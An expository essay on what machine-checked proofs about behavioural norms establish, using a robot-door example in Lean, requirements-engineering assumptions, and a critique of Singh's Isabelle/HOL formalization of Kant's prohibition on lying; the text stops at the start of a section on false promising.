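# Machine-checked proofs about behavioural norms and the unverified premises they rest on

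## What a machine-checked proof about a norm establishes

A norm is a rule that forbids, permits or requires some behaviour, such as "do not lie" or "keep a safe distance". Philosophers have used computers to check arguments that an act is forbidden, and engineers have used them to check that a car or a piece of software follows a rule. In a machine-checked proof, a program verifies every step against fixed rules of logic, which catches gaps that a tired or sympathetic reader might miss. The program does not verify the background premises, which are the statements the proof uses but does not establish. In proofs about norms, these tend to be about what words mean, what people believe, which conventions they keep and how the physical world behaves. If a background premise is false, the forbidden behaviour can happen even though the proof is correct.

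### A robot at a door

Suppose a delivery robot in an office building has a single norm, that it must not enter an occupied room. Its program lets it enter only when a sensor by the door reads "empty". Write Enter(t) for "the robot enters at time t", Reads(t) for "the sensor reads 'empty' at time t", and Occ(t) for "someone is in the room at time t". The program guarantees that Enter(t) implies Reads(t), whereas the norm requires that Enter(t) imply not-Occ(t).

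Nothing in the program yields the norm, because the program concerns a sensor reading and the norm concerns people. The missing link is the premise that if the sensor reads "empty", the room is empty. With that premise the proof takes two steps. Suppose the robot enters at t. By the program, the sensor reads "empty" at t, and by the premise about the sensor, nobody is in the room at t. In Lean, a proof assistant (a program in which people write proofs and have them checked), the whole thing looks like this:

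```
theorem keeps_out {T : Type} (Enter Reads Occ : T → Prop)
    (program : ∀ t, Enter t → Reads t)
    (sensor  : ∀ t, Reads t → ¬ Occ t) :
    ∀ t, Enter t → ¬ Occ t :=
  fun t h => sensor t (program t h)
```

The last line is the proof. Lean checks that the output of `program` fits the input of `sensor`, and that the result matches the stated conclusion. It accepts the line labelled `sensor` as given and doesn't test a real sensor, so the theorem would still pass if the installed device read "empty" whenever the person inside sat still. The theorem establishes that if the program and the sensor are as described, the robot keeps out of occupied rooms.

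### The general form

Other proofs of this kind have the same structure. They show that background premises and a description of the system together entail the norm, meaning that the norm holds in every possible situation where the premises and the description hold.

*Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, set out this form for requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system should achieve. Later authors write the formula as K, S ⊢ R, meaning that domain assumptions K and a specification S together entail the requirements R. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary drawn from the paper, distinguishes the three by grammatical mood. A requirement is optative and expresses what the customer wants. A domain assumption is indicative and describes the environment as it is whatever the machine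 does. A specification is also optative, but a programmer can implement it directly. For the robot, R is the norm, S is the program and K is the premise about the sensor.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of a zoo turnstile, where entries must never exceed payments. The controlling computer can register coins and pushes on the barrier, and can lock and unlock it, but cannot detect an entry. So the paper's rules allow a specification to mention only events that the machine shares with its environment, and to constrain only events that the machine controls. Everything else has to come from stated facts about the turnstile, for instance that nobody enters without first pushing and that nobody can push a locked barrier.

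By those rules the robot theorem above is badly written, because the program controls only a command to the motors, not whether the robot enters. The specification should say that the program issues the command only when the sensor reads "empty". The norm then also depends on a second premise, that the robot enters only on command. A robot that rolls through the door on a sloping floor violates the norm even if its sensor and program are perfect. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) identifies the same two kinds of premise in a textbook example about train doors, and states explicitly that the requirement holds only if the assumptions about both the sensor and the actuator hold.

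The theorem also makes the unstated assumption that the reading and the entry happen at the same time t. Jackson and Zave make a similar assumption explicitly when they treat a push as one instantaneous event shared by the turnstile and the computer, and they judge the signal delay small enough to ignore. This is harder to defend for a robot that takes two seconds to cross a threshold, since somebody may walk in during those two seconds.

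*A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) presents the standard cautionary example, which concerns an aircraft's reverse thrust. The requirement is that the pilot can engage reverse thrust if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. The domain assumptions are that the aircraft is moving on the runway if and only if its wheels are turning, and that sensors detect pulses if and only if the wheels are turning. The specification permits reverse thrust if and only if there are pulses. The requirement follows, and any proof assistant would confirm it. On a wet runway, the wheels slid without turning, the avionics blocked reverse thrust, and the aircraft overshot. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde connects the example with an Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw, but says only that the false assumption "might have" led to the incident. Whether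 or not it did, the derivation is valid, and its premise that the aircraft is moving if and only if its wheels are turning is false on a wet runway.

Godfrey and colleagues list three things an engineer can do when the entailment fails: strengthen the specification, strengthen the domain knowledge, or weaken the requirement. Giving the robot a second sensor costs money, and weakening the norm needs somebody's consent, but adding the assumption "the sensor is never wrong" takes only one line of text. Unless someone then tests the sensor, that line merely moves the defect from the proof into its premises.

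### Four kinds of background premise

Premises fall into four groups according to what it would take to find them false: definitions, beliefs, conventions and facts about the world.

"A room is occupied if at least one person is inside its walls" is a definition, so no observation can refute it. In Jackson and Zave's turnstile example, seeing two pushes in a row would refute the claim that pushes and entries alternate, but no observation could contradict their definitions of the lock's states. As van Lamsweerde notes, definitions have no truth value but still need checking for adequacy. The definition of "occupied" above leaves out a person standing in the doorway. A robot could knock her over and still comply with the norm as written, and the proof would be sound but would concern the wrong norm.

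Some norms, such as the norm against lying, depend on what an agent believes to be true. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) uses a logic with separate operators for belief, obligation and goals. Under one of its rules, if an agent believes that it ought to do something when a condition holds, and believes that the condition holds, then doing it becomes the agent's goal. The rule applies whether or not the condition actually holds. The premise "At noon the robot believes the room is empty" is about the robot's stored state, so it can be true while the room is full. Proofs that rest on such premises can deliver belief-relative verdicts, which depend on what the agent believed, even if the belief was false.

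Suppose next that the building has no sensors. Staff hang a red tag on the door when they are working inside, and the robot enters only where there is no tag. The premise "no tag, nobody inside" now rests on a convention. Most later work on conventions starts from David Lewis's analysis in *Convention* (1969), which he meant to cover even tacit conventions that nobody ever agreed on. *Defining convention* lists his conditions. Everyone in the community conforms, and everyone believes that the others do. The others' conforming gives each person a reason to conform, and people generally prefer that the others conform. The habit is arbitrary, since a different one would have worked too. Finally, all this is common knowledge, meaning that people know it, know that the others know it, and so on. The conditions are meant to exclude mere regularities, such as eating and sleeping, which the Stanford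 Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes are universal but not conventions.

*David Lewis On Convention* (2020) argues that a convention is not a regularity of the kind Lewis describes. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) concedes that his is still arguably the received view, but argues that a single person can also have conventions, which coordinate her past and future selves. These disputes matter less for a proof about the robot than one feature of Lewis's account. Mutual expectation sustains the use of tags, so the premise can fail even when no equipment has broken. A contractor who has never heard of the tags is enough to make it fail. The robot's own conduct could also make it fail, because if the robot often entered tagged rooms by mistake, staff would have less reason to hang tags, and a premise that was true on the day of the proof would stop being true.

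The remaining kind is fact about the world, which van Lamsweerde divides into three, using an automatic car handbrake as his example. Domain properties follow from natural laws and always hold. Domain hypotheses, such as "handbrakes are never used below temperatures of –50°", may fail. Expectations prescribe behaviour that the machine cannot enforce, such as that a driver who wants to start shall press the accelerator. An expectation is close to being a norm for somebody else. Godfrey and colleagues give the example of traffic lights. To conclude that perpendicular traffic never collides from the fact that perpendicular directions never show green together, one must add that drivers behave legally and cars function correctly. They suggest replacing the premise about drivers with something like "99.99% of drivers stop at a red light", which is more realistic but no longer supports the conclusion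 that collisions never happen.

### Two tasks and the tools for them

A machine-checked proof about a norm can be one of two types. The first proves that an act is forbidden. For example, from "it is forbidden to endanger people" and "entering an occupied room endangers people", one might derive that entering an occupied room is forbidden. Singh's proof in Isabelle/HOL that Kant's ethics forbids lying is of this type. The second proves that a system obeys a prohibition, as the Lean theorem does. That theorem has no symbol for "forbidden". The norm is simply the property the system is proved to satisfy, so the proof would work equally well for a foolish or wicked norm.

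A false premise has different consequences in the two cases. If entering an occupied room does not endanger people, the argument for the prohibition fails, though the prohibition may still be right for some other reason. If the sensor premise is false, a robot may be driving into people even though its owners hold a certificate that it cannot.

To express "forbidden", a formal language needs deontic logic, which adds operators for "obligatory", "permitted" and "forbidden". Suppose a robot is forbidden to enter occupied rooms, and a second norm requires it to stop if it has entered one. If the prohibition is written as the statement that the robot never enters occupied rooms, a robot that has entered one contradicts the premises, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. Deontic logic avoids this by separating what ought to happen from what does happen. *Harnessing Higher-Order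 (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) uses a version with conditional obligations ("this ought to be so, given that"), designed to handle a secondary duty that takes effect when a primary one is breached.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller work in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant like Lean and Rocq. In all three, a person states the definitions, premises and conclusion, a person or an automated search supplies the steps, and the program checks them. Isabelle also includes Nitpick, a model finder that searches for a countermodel, a small situation in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used Nitpick to check whether their logic implies that everything that is the case is also obligatory. Nitpick found a countermodel, so the logic does not imply this. If it did, "obligatory" would be useless for criticising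 what happens.

A model checker takes a description of a system with finitely many states and explores every state the system can reach. If the rule being checked fails somewhere, the model checker returns the steps that led there. Model checkers suit proofs that a system obeys a prohibition, but most proofs that an act is forbidden need the more expressive language of a proof assistant.

### Three checks on the robot proof

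The robot example is small enough to work through by hand, as a model finder would by computer. At any moment, three yes-or-no questions (does the robot enter, does the sensor read "empty", is someone inside) give eight possible situations. The program rules out the two in which the robot enters without an "empty" reading, leaving six.

Without the premise about the sensor, exactly one of the six situations is a countermodel, the one in which the sensor reads "empty", someone is inside, and the robot enters. This shows that the theorem needs the premise or something in its place. A failed attempt to prove the theorem without it would have shown less, since a cleverer proof might exist. The countermodel also describes the accident that the engineers should worry about. Restoring the premise excludes two of the six situations, including this one, and the norm holds in the other four.

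Deleting a premise can also have no effect on the proof. Suppose the designers had also listed the premise that the room has only one door. The same proof would go through without it, so it is an idle premise, one that the theorem lists but the proof never uses. Simply deleting it would be a mistake. The designers presumably included it because they feared that someone might come in by another door between the reading and the entry. The premise is idle because the theorem uses the same time t for both events, which leaves that danger out of the model.

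The last check is whether the premises can all be true together. Suppose an engineer copies in two lines from a test set-up, one saying that the sensor always reads "empty" and the other that someone is in the room at noon. Together they contradict the premise about the sensor, because the room would have to be both empty and occupied at noon. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, so the premises would yield a vacuous proof of the norm, and equally a proof that the robot enters every occupied room in the building. Requirements engineers have guarded against this for some time. *Mixed-Variable Requirements Roadmaps* (2011) attributes to Zave and Jackson the condition that the specification be consistent with the domain assumptions, and *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (2015) points out that without this condition every inconsistent specification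 would count as a solution.

A proof can be vacuous even when its premises are consistent. If a bug stops the robot from ever entering a room, the norm holds because its condition, "the robot enters", is never true. A plain consistency test misses this because a robot that never leaves the corridor satisfies every premise. A better test looks for a situation in which all the premises hold and the robot does enter. One of the four situations left in the example qualifies: the sensor reads "empty", the room is empty, and the robot enters.

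The original theorem passes, with no idle premise, countermodel or contradiction, but its sensor may still fail to detect people who sit still. Godfrey and colleagues distinguish proving things about a model, which is mathematics, from proving that the model is correct, which is empirical work. Logic can at least help direct the empirical work. In van Lamsweerde's method of obstacle analysis, an analyst negates a doubtful premise and asks what circumstances would make the negation true. In his handbrake example, the controller releases the brake when the motor speeds up, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver wants to start. Air conditioning also speeds up the motor, so on a hot day the brake could come off when nobody intends to drive away.

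Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, partly automate the search for failures in a car that brakes when a learned detector spots a pedestrian. They generate scenes in a driving simulator, varying the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction of travel, and keep those in which the car fails to brake under conditions it should handle. The failures involve small children, people crossing from left to right, and bad weather. They treat extreme fog differently, as a sign that the assumptions about where the car may operate need tightening. They do not claim to find every failure, because the search covers only the features that someone thought to include in the scene generator.

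## The prohibition of lying in Isabelle/HOL

Immanuel Kant argued that a single principle, the categorical imperative, justifies every moral requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy* describes it as a principle of practical rationality that we must follow whatever we happen to desire. Its first version, the Formula of Universal Law, permits you to act only on principles that you could at the same time will everyone to act on. Kant thought that lying failed this test, and in a 1797 essay he argued that you must tell the truth even to a murderer who comes to your door and asks where your friend is hiding. *Bidding farewell to Kant’s ‘murderer at the door’* (Timmermann, 2025) reports that interpreters have called the essay "grotesque" and "morally perverse", and that none of Kant's other works has scared more students off his moral theory.

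In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) added the Formula of Universal Law to Isabelle/HOL as an axiom, a statement accepted without proof. She then obtained machine-checked proofs that lying is prohibited, joking is permissible, and lying to the murderer is permissible. In her Harvard thesis on the system, Singh claims that it can judge actions given "minimal factual background". As printed, the proof against lying does not use even a premise about lying, and the same steps would also prove that telling the truth is prohibited.

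### What the contradiction is

Kant's formula rules out principles that you could not will as universal laws without contradiction, but his readers disagree about what sort of contradiction he meant. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, distinguishes three readings. On the logical reading, the act would become inconceivable if everyone did it. On the teleological reading, universal practice would clash with a natural purpose. On the practical reading, which she defends, the act would no longer achieve your purpose if everyone used it for that purpose, so in willing the universal practice you would will the defeat of your own aim.

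The logical reading has difficulty with violence. Promising is a practice that dies out if everyone breaks its rules, so a world in which everyone makes false promises is arguably a world without promises. Killing, however, depends only on the laws of nature. Korsgaard imagines a mother who kills children that cry at night more than average, in order to get enough sleep. Killing would remain possible even if all mothers did this, so the logical reading would find no contradiction. The practical reading, as Singh explains it, does find a contradiction, because the woman's own mother might then have killed her in infancy, and she could not have secured her own life, which she needs in order to sleep.

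Korsgaard (1986) applies the practical reading to lies in *The Right to Lie*. We believe what people tell us in a given context because people there mostly say what they think. Lies usually work by deceiving, so if everyone in that context lied, the lies would deceive nobody and achieve nothing. A false story told as a joke is different because its purpose is to amuse, which it can do even if nobody believes it.

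The murderer at the door is different for another reason. Lying to him would work even as a universal practice, so the formula permits it. A murderer who hopes to get information by asking must suppose that you do not know who he is, so he would have no reason to expect a lie from you even if he knew that everyone lied to murderers. Korsgaard restricts this argument to murderers who conceal their purpose. If one announces his intentions, she thinks you should refuse to answer, though you may lie if he extorts an answer by force. She also holds that another of Kant's formulas, which requires treating people as ends and never merely as means, condemns every lie.

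Singh describes the debates over the correct interpretation of the universal-law formula as "close to settled", but *Kantian Maxims and Lying* disputes Korsgaard's result and argues that the formula does commit Kant to the ban on lying. A machine-checked proof cannot settle this disagreement. Singh's axiom encodes Korsgaard's reading, so a reader who rejects that reading has no reason to accept the axiom.

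### Singh's definitions

Singh works in a dyadic deontic logic, in which O{A|B} means that A is obligatory in context B. The logic evaluates every statement at possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Its Isabelle version is part of LogiKEy, a larger programme that Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) present in *Designing Normative Theories of Ethical and Legal Reasoning* as a method for building and testing deontic logics and normative theories. Singh's own contribution is about 100 lines built on this library.

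Kant's test applies to maxims, the principles on which people understand themselves to be acting. Singh defines a maxim M as a triple (C, A, G), meaning "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G". In one of her examples, the circumstances are being short of cash, the act is a false promise to repay a loan, and the goal is easy money. The other definitions, in her notation, are these, where s is a person, p ranges over all people and w over all worlds:

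| Term | As printed | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Willing | will M s ≡ ∀w (C ⟶ A(s)) w | Wherever the circumstances hold, s does the act |
| Effective | effective M s ≡ ∀w (will (C, A, G) s ⟺ G) w | The goal comes about exactly where s wills the maxim |
| Not universalizable | not_universalizable M s ≡ [∀w (∀p will M p) ⟶ ¬ effective M s] | If everyone wills the maxim, it is not effective |
| Well-formed | well_formed (C, A, G) s ≡ ∀w (¬(C ⟶ G) ∧ ¬(C ⟶ A s)) w | Singh's gloss: the circumstances do not contain the act and goal |
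| Formula of Universal Law | ∀M, s (∀w well-formed M s w) ⟶ (not_universalizable M s ⟶ ∀w prohibited M s w) | If a maxim is well-formed and not universalizable, it is prohibited |

The paper has no formal definition of "prohibited", "permissible", "lie" or "joke". It explains the last two in comments beside the proofs.

Singh added the well-formedness condition to Kant's account. She found that without such a condition the axiom led to contradictions, which she traced to maxims such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". She excludes such maxims because they cannot guide anyone. She counts this as a philosophical discovery made with the help of the machine.

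The maxim is an input that no proof assistant can verify. Singh acknowledges that a man called John Doe could pass the test by writing his own name into the circumstances of a maxim about lying for money, because few people have that name. Her system cannot detect that the name is morally irrelevant. She also discusses a man whose maxim is to marry another man because he wants to spend his life with him. Critics object that if everyone adopted this maxim, sexual reproduction would end, and Kantians reply that the real maxim is to marry the person one loves. The person who writes the maxim has to choose between these versions before the system can test it.

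### Premises about trust and belief

To get from the axiom to a verdict about lying, Singh adds premises about how people form beliefs. For the cases of lying and joking she uses the "convention of trust":

∀t w. ((∀p. utter_falsehood p t w) ⟶ (∀p. ¬ (believe p t) w))

The premise is that if everyone at some world utters the false statement t, then nobody at that world believes t. She defends it by arguing that we tend to believe people only if they are trustworthy in the context, and that communication breaks down when trust erodes. She calls the premise "so well-accepted that most philosophers do not bother to justify it".

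The first of three further premises in the murderer's case is that protecting the victim requires the murderer to believe that she is not at home. Singh describes this as Korsgaard's assumption that he believes you and so will not search the house. The formula itself is only a one-way implication from the victim's safety to the murderer's belief.

The "convention of belief" comes next. Under it, a person who believes that someone else is uttering a sentence as a falsehood does not believe the sentence. Singh calls this "almost definitional". She writes that if you tell her it is raining and she thinks you are lying, she will think that it is sunny, but her formula implies only that she will not believe it is raining. The difference would matter in the case of the murderer at the door, because a murderer who always inferred the opposite of a suspected lie would learn where the victim was.

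The last premise concerns universal awareness. Singh calls it the "universalizability assumption" and admits it is the heaviest. Under it, if a maxim is universalized, and person 1 believes that person 2 believes the circumstances hold, then person 1 believes that person 2 does the act. Singh's defence is that people notice what others do, so if everyone short of cash makes false promises, everyone will come to expect it. But learning this from observation would take time and many exposed lies, whereas the premise makes the awareness immediate and complete.

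### The printed proof

Isabelle numbers the assumptions of a theorem, and the one that Singh calls `lying_prohibited` has five:

1. m is a maxim consisting of circumstances c, act a and goal g.
2. m is well-formed for every person at every world.
3. m is a lie, meaning that the act requires knowingly uttering a falsehood and the goal requires that someone believe it.
4. The convention of trust holds.
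5. The circumstances hold at every world.

The proof has three steps, and each cites the facts it may use. The first cites assumptions 1, 2 and 5 and shows that if everyone wills m at every world, the goal fails wherever the circumstances hold. The second cites assumptions 1 and 2 and shows that m is not universalizable. The third applies the axiom, with assumption 2, to conclude that m is prohibited. The other facts cited in the proof are library rules for taking triples apart.

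The proof never cites assumptions 3 and 4, the definition of a lie and the convention of trust. A step in Isabelle can use an assumption only if the step names it, so the proof uses neither. Yet the first step appears to be the central claim of Korsgaard's argument, that universal practice defeats the goal. It is strange that this claim can be derived without first identifying the practice as lying.

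The reason is assumption 2. The following objection is derived from Singh's printed definitions, which could differ from her public source code, and does not come from the literature.

In this logic, "if C then G" is false at a world only when C is true and G is false there, so ¬(C ⟶ G) means that the circumstances hold and the goal is not reached. Likewise, ¬(C ⟶ A s) means that the circumstances hold and s does not do the act. Singh's definition requires both to hold at every world. Assumption 2 therefore confines the theorem to a set of worlds in which the circumstances always hold, nobody ever does the act and nobody ever reaches the goal.

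To will m is to do the act when the circumstances hold. In such a world the circumstances hold and nobody does the act, so nobody wills m. The statement "if everyone wills m, then m is not effective" therefore has a false condition, which makes the statement true. By definition, then, m is not universalizable, and the axiom prohibits it.

The second half of that conditional is actually false. At every world I do not will m and the goal does not come about, so the goal and my willing match perfectly, and m counts as effective. The conditional is true solely because its condition can never be met, which makes this a vacuous proof. In Lean, with W for worlds and P for people, the whole argument takes one line:

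```
theorem not_universalizable {W P : Type} (me : P)
    (C G : W → Prop) (A : P → W → Prop)
    (wf : ∀ w, ¬ (C w → G w) ∧ ¬ (C w → A me w)) :
    ∀ w, (∀ p, C w → A p w) → ¬ ((C w → A me w) ↔ G w) :=
  fun w everyone => absurd (everyone me) (wf w).2
```

If everyone wills the maxim, then I do. But well-formedness implies that I do not, and anything follows from that contradiction. The theorem contains no symbol for a falsehood or a belief.

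So A could stand for any act. For example, if the maxim "When someone asks me the time, I will tell her correctly, so that she knows it" satisfies the printed condition, the axiom prohibits it by the same steps. Every well-formed maxim automatically fails the universalizability test, so the printed Formula of Universal Law is logically equivalent to "every well-formed maxim is prohibited".

It is also impossible to violate the prohibition. If a person lies at even one world, the maxim is not well-formed for that person, so the axiom no longer prohibits them from lying.

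Part of Singh's output supports this reading. Before adding the axiom, she used Nitpick to check whether it already followed from the base logic. Nitpick found a countermodel with one world and one person, in which the circumstances hold, the person does not do the act, and the goal fails. The model is a counterexample to the axiom only if its maxim is well-formed, not universalizable and not prohibited. But nobody in the model wills the maxim, and it is effective under the printed definition, so it can only be "not universalizable" in the vacuous way. Because Nitpick ran on the code rather than on the paper, this result is some evidence that the two agree.

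The error is probably a misplaced "not". Singh wanted to exclude maxims whose circumstances already contain the goal, as in the breakfast example. For C not to contain G, there need only be at least one world where C holds without G. The printed formula instead requires C to hold without G at every world.

Singh's caption mistakenly describes the proof as relying on the definition of lying and the convention of trust. Isabelle could not detect this error because the caption is free text. Diekmann (2023), in *Einführung in Mathematische Modellierung mit Isabelle/HOL am Beispiel Philosophie*, which develops a different model of the categorical imperative, explains that every proof must pass through a core of about 2,500 lines of code, while the free text around it gets little or no checking. Singh also argues that the system is explainable because Isabelle can list the facts used in a proof.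 She is right about that, and the list for this proof shows that the caption is mistaken.

### The joke and the murderer

Singh's other two theorems conclude that something is permissible, but her axiom only implies that what fails to universalize is prohibited. It doesn't imply that whatever universalizes is permissible, so a proof of permission must rely on something else, such as the definition of "permissible", the base logic or a contradiction among the premises.

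Like the theorem about lying, the theorem about joking assumes that its maxim is well-formed for everyone at every world. By the derivation above, the axiom therefore prohibits the joke. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", the theorem's assumptions contradict the axiom, and Singh's system proves both that the joke is prohibited and that it is not. The paper does not define "permissible", so readers cannot tell from the printed text whether this contradiction arises.

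The proof cites assumptions 1, 2 and 3 (the maxim, its well-formedness and the definition of a joke). It cites neither the convention of trust, which the caption again lists, nor the axiom. According to the comment, a joke has a goal that does not require anyone to believe the falsehood. One natural way to write "does not require" is to deny the conditional "if the goal comes about, someone believes the falsehood". That denial can be true only at a world where the goal comes about, and well-formedness rules out every such world. If Singh wrote the definition this way, assumptions 2 and 3 contradict each other, and any conclusion follows from them, including that the joke is permissible and that it is obligatory. With a different definition, the proof might not have this problem.

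The theorem about the murderer has six assumptions, but its proof cites only the first, that the murderer's maxim is well-formed for the murderer, and the last, that the murderer is at the door in every world. Singh notes in a comment that the common-sense assumptions are unused, and explains that they are not strong enough to generate a prohibition against lying to a liar. Failing to derive a prohibition does not prove that such a lie is permissible, because the premises might be too weak to decide either way.

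The proof does not use the second assumption, that your own maxim is well-formed for you. Together with the axiom, this assumption yields the opposite verdict, that lying to the murderer is prohibited. It is also odd that a verdict on your maxim should depend on the form of the murderer's maxim. Two contradictory premises would produce this pattern, and definitions that the paper does not print might also produce it.

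The proof's six assumptions also omit the point Korsgaard's argument depends on, that the murderer thinks you do not know who he is. The premise about universal awareness was presumably meant to use this point, since it applies only when one person believes that another believes the circumstances hold. Kant's critics and Korsgaard disagree about this case, and the proof reaches Korsgaard's conclusion without her reason for it.

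### Why the consistency check missed this

After adding the axiom, Singh checked for contradictions by using Nitpick to search for a model, a situation in which all the axioms are true. Nitpick found one with a single world and two people, so the axiom is consistent with the base logic.

The axiom's consistency does not show that it is consistent with the assumptions of each theorem, because the search did not include them. For example, the rule "Nobody under 18 may buy wine" is consistent on its own, but it contradicts a story in which Anna is 16 and may buy wine. To test the theorem about joking, one would run Nitpick on the axiom and all five assumptions to look for a situation in which they all hold.

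Even this fuller search would not be enough for the theorem about lying. Going by Singh's comments on what a lie is, there is a model with one world and one person, who is in the right circumstances and says nothing. All five assumptions can hold in that model, and the axiom can prohibit the lie even though the person never tells it. As with the robot that never left the corridor, the useful search is for a situation in which the assumptions hold and everyone wills the maxim. No such situation exists under the printed definition, so searching for one would have exposed the fault.

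### Repairing well-formedness

A repaired definition should require only that, for a maxim (C, A, G) and person s, there is at least one world where C holds without G and at least one where C holds without s doing A. An ordinary lie meets this requirement, but the breakfast maxim still fails because there is no world where someone eats breakfast without eating breakfast.

The repair also requires deciding whether willing can vary between worlds. The printed definition begins "at all worlds", but the proof lets a person will a maxim at one world and not at another. Under the printed definition, the repaired condition would be useless, because one world where a person does not act would again mean that the person never wills the maxim. I therefore assume that willing a maxim at a given world means doing the act at that world if the circumstances hold there.

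The proof now has to go through lying. Take any world where everyone wills the maxim. The circumstances hold there by assumption 5, so everyone does the act, which by the definition of a lie means that everyone utters the falsehood t. By the convention of trust, nobody believes t. The goal requires that somebody believe it, so the goal fails. I will the maxim along with everyone else and do not reach its goal, so the maxim is not effective, and the axiom prohibits it. In Lean, the part that leads to the failure of the goal looks like this:

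```
theorem goal_fails {W P T : Type} (t : T)
    (C G : W → Prop) (A : P → W → Prop)
    (utter believe : P → T → W → Prop)
    (lie_act  : ∀ p w, A p w → utter p t w)
    (lie_goal : ∀ w, G w → ∃ q, believe q t w)
    (trust    : ∀ w, (∀ p, utter p t w) → ∀ q, ¬ believe q t w)
    (circ     : ∀ w, C w) :
    ∀ w, (∀ p, C w → A p w) → ¬ G w :=
  fun w everyone goal =>
    let ⟨q, hq⟩ := lie_goal w goal
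    trust w (fun p => lie_act p w (everyone p (circ w))) q hq
```

The last two lines use all four premises. The premises allow a world in which everyone lies, nobody believes the lie and the goal fails, alongside another in which nobody lies, so the result is not vacuous.

If we now delete the convention of trust, the prohibition of lying no longer follows. The countermodel has two worlds in which the circumstances hold. In the first, everyone lies, someone believes the lie and the goal is achieved. In the second, nobody lies and the goal is not achieved. The second world provides both exceptions that well-formedness requires. The first shows that the maxim is effective when everyone wills it, so the maxim is universalizable and the axiom does not prohibit it. If we suppose that nothing is prohibited except what the axiom prohibits, lying is not prohibited in this model.

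That supposition makes sense only if a prohibition applies to the whole maxim, including its goal. Someone who takes a walk in order to be the only person walking has a self-defeating maxim, because the goal fails if everyone walks. If prohibitions ignored goals, the axiom would forbid walking for any purpose. It would also forbid staying at home, because someone could stay home in order to be the only person who does. Any repair of Singh's system would need a definition of "prohibited" that avoids this, and would then need a new consistency check, since the weaker condition lets the axiom apply to more maxims.

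The repaired test is also stricter than Korsgaard's. Suppose farmers dance during a drought to make it rain. If everyone danced, it would not rain, so the test prohibits the maxim. But the dance would not have worked for one farmer either, so universal practice has not undermined it. To match Korsgaard's test, the definition should add the condition that the act can achieve its goal when other people do not do it.

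The convention of trust raises a deeper difficulty because it applies when everyone utters t, including the people who are supposed to be deceived. If lying is, in Timmermann's shorthand, asserting what one does not believe to be true, then when everyone at a world is lying about t, no one there believes t, whatever their conventions. The premise is then true by definition, and the formal proof needs it only because nothing else there connects lying with disbelief. Adding that connection would rule out the first world of the countermodel, where someone believes the falsehood she is knowingly uttering.

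This happens because Singh treats circumstances as true or false of a whole world, while acts belong to individuals. If the circumstances hold, they hold for everyone, so no one is left to listen. For example, when everyone wills the maxim of lying to the murderer, that includes the murderer, who then lies to himself.

If circumstances belonged to individuals too, some people could speak while others listened. The trust premise would then be roughly that if everyone in circumstances C lies about t, a listener who believes the speaker is in C, and knows how people in C behave, does not believe the speaker. This is close to Korsgaard's claim about contexts, and it concerns a real convention that could fail. It would also separate her three cases for the right reasons. When listeners recognise the circumstances, universal lying stops them believing the speaker, so the lie fails. The joke does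 not need to be believed. The murderer still believes the lie because he does not think you believe you are talking to a murderer.

However, this premise would not rule out some other lies. Suppose a boy breaks a vase while nobody is looking and blames the cat. His father does not know that the boy broke it, and truthful children also blame cats, so the premise does not show that the father would stop believing such stories. Such lies are common, and Kant certainly meant to forbid them.

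### Eight tests against two rivals

Singh also tested how faithful her encoding was to Kant. She took eight properties from the philosophical literature and from moral intuition, wrote each as a statement in the logic, and used Isabelle to look for a proof or a countermodel. She compared her version with two others. The first, a control, was the base logic with no added axiom. The second was Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalization, built around the idea that what is permissible for one person is permissible for everyone. Singh implemented it herself because Kroy never had.

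| Test | Base logic | Kroy | Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula does not already follow from the base logic | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Obligations apply to all people alike | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Obligations never contradict each other | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Obligations to do A and to do B amount to an obligation to do both | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Acts that are impossible to universalize are prohibited | Fail | Fail | Pass |
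| The system represents maxims, not just acts | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| The system can prohibit conventional acts, such as false promising | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| The system can prohibit natural acts, such as killing | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Singh checked her encoding against these tests as she wrote it, as in test-driven development. This is a sensible way to build a system, but it weakens the comparison because neither rival was revised against the tests.

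The larger weakness is that the printed axiom is equivalent to "every well-formed maxim is prohibited". Both pass exactly the same tests, so none of the eight can distinguish Kant's formula from a rule that has nothing to do with universal practice. The last two tests check only whether the system can prohibit certain acts, which is easy for a rule that prohibits every well-formed maxim. The test for contradictory obligations also offers little protection, because the axiom never forbids both an act and its omission at once. The two cannot both be well-formed in the printed sense, since that would require a person to do neither.

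No test in the list checks that a harmless maxim comes out permissible, or that a prohibition disappears when its reason is removed. Both tests would be easy to add. For the first, one could take the maxim of telling people the correct time, assume that it is well-formed, and try to prove in Isabelle that it is prohibited. For the second, one could delete the convention of trust and run `lying_prohibited` again. With the printed definitions both proofs would succeed, and either success would be a reason to doubt the definitions. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026), which cites Singh's paper, builds another logic for the same formula, and the same two tests would be worth running there.

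## False promising and the premise that trust collapses

Kant considers a person who needs money and promises to repay a loan without intending to. He argued that if everyone in need did this, "no one would believe what was promised him", and such promises would no longer bring in any money. In *Kant Can't Get No . . . Contradiction*, Sesardić (2020) lists six philosophers who consider this one of Kant's best or clearest examples, then disputes every step of the argument.

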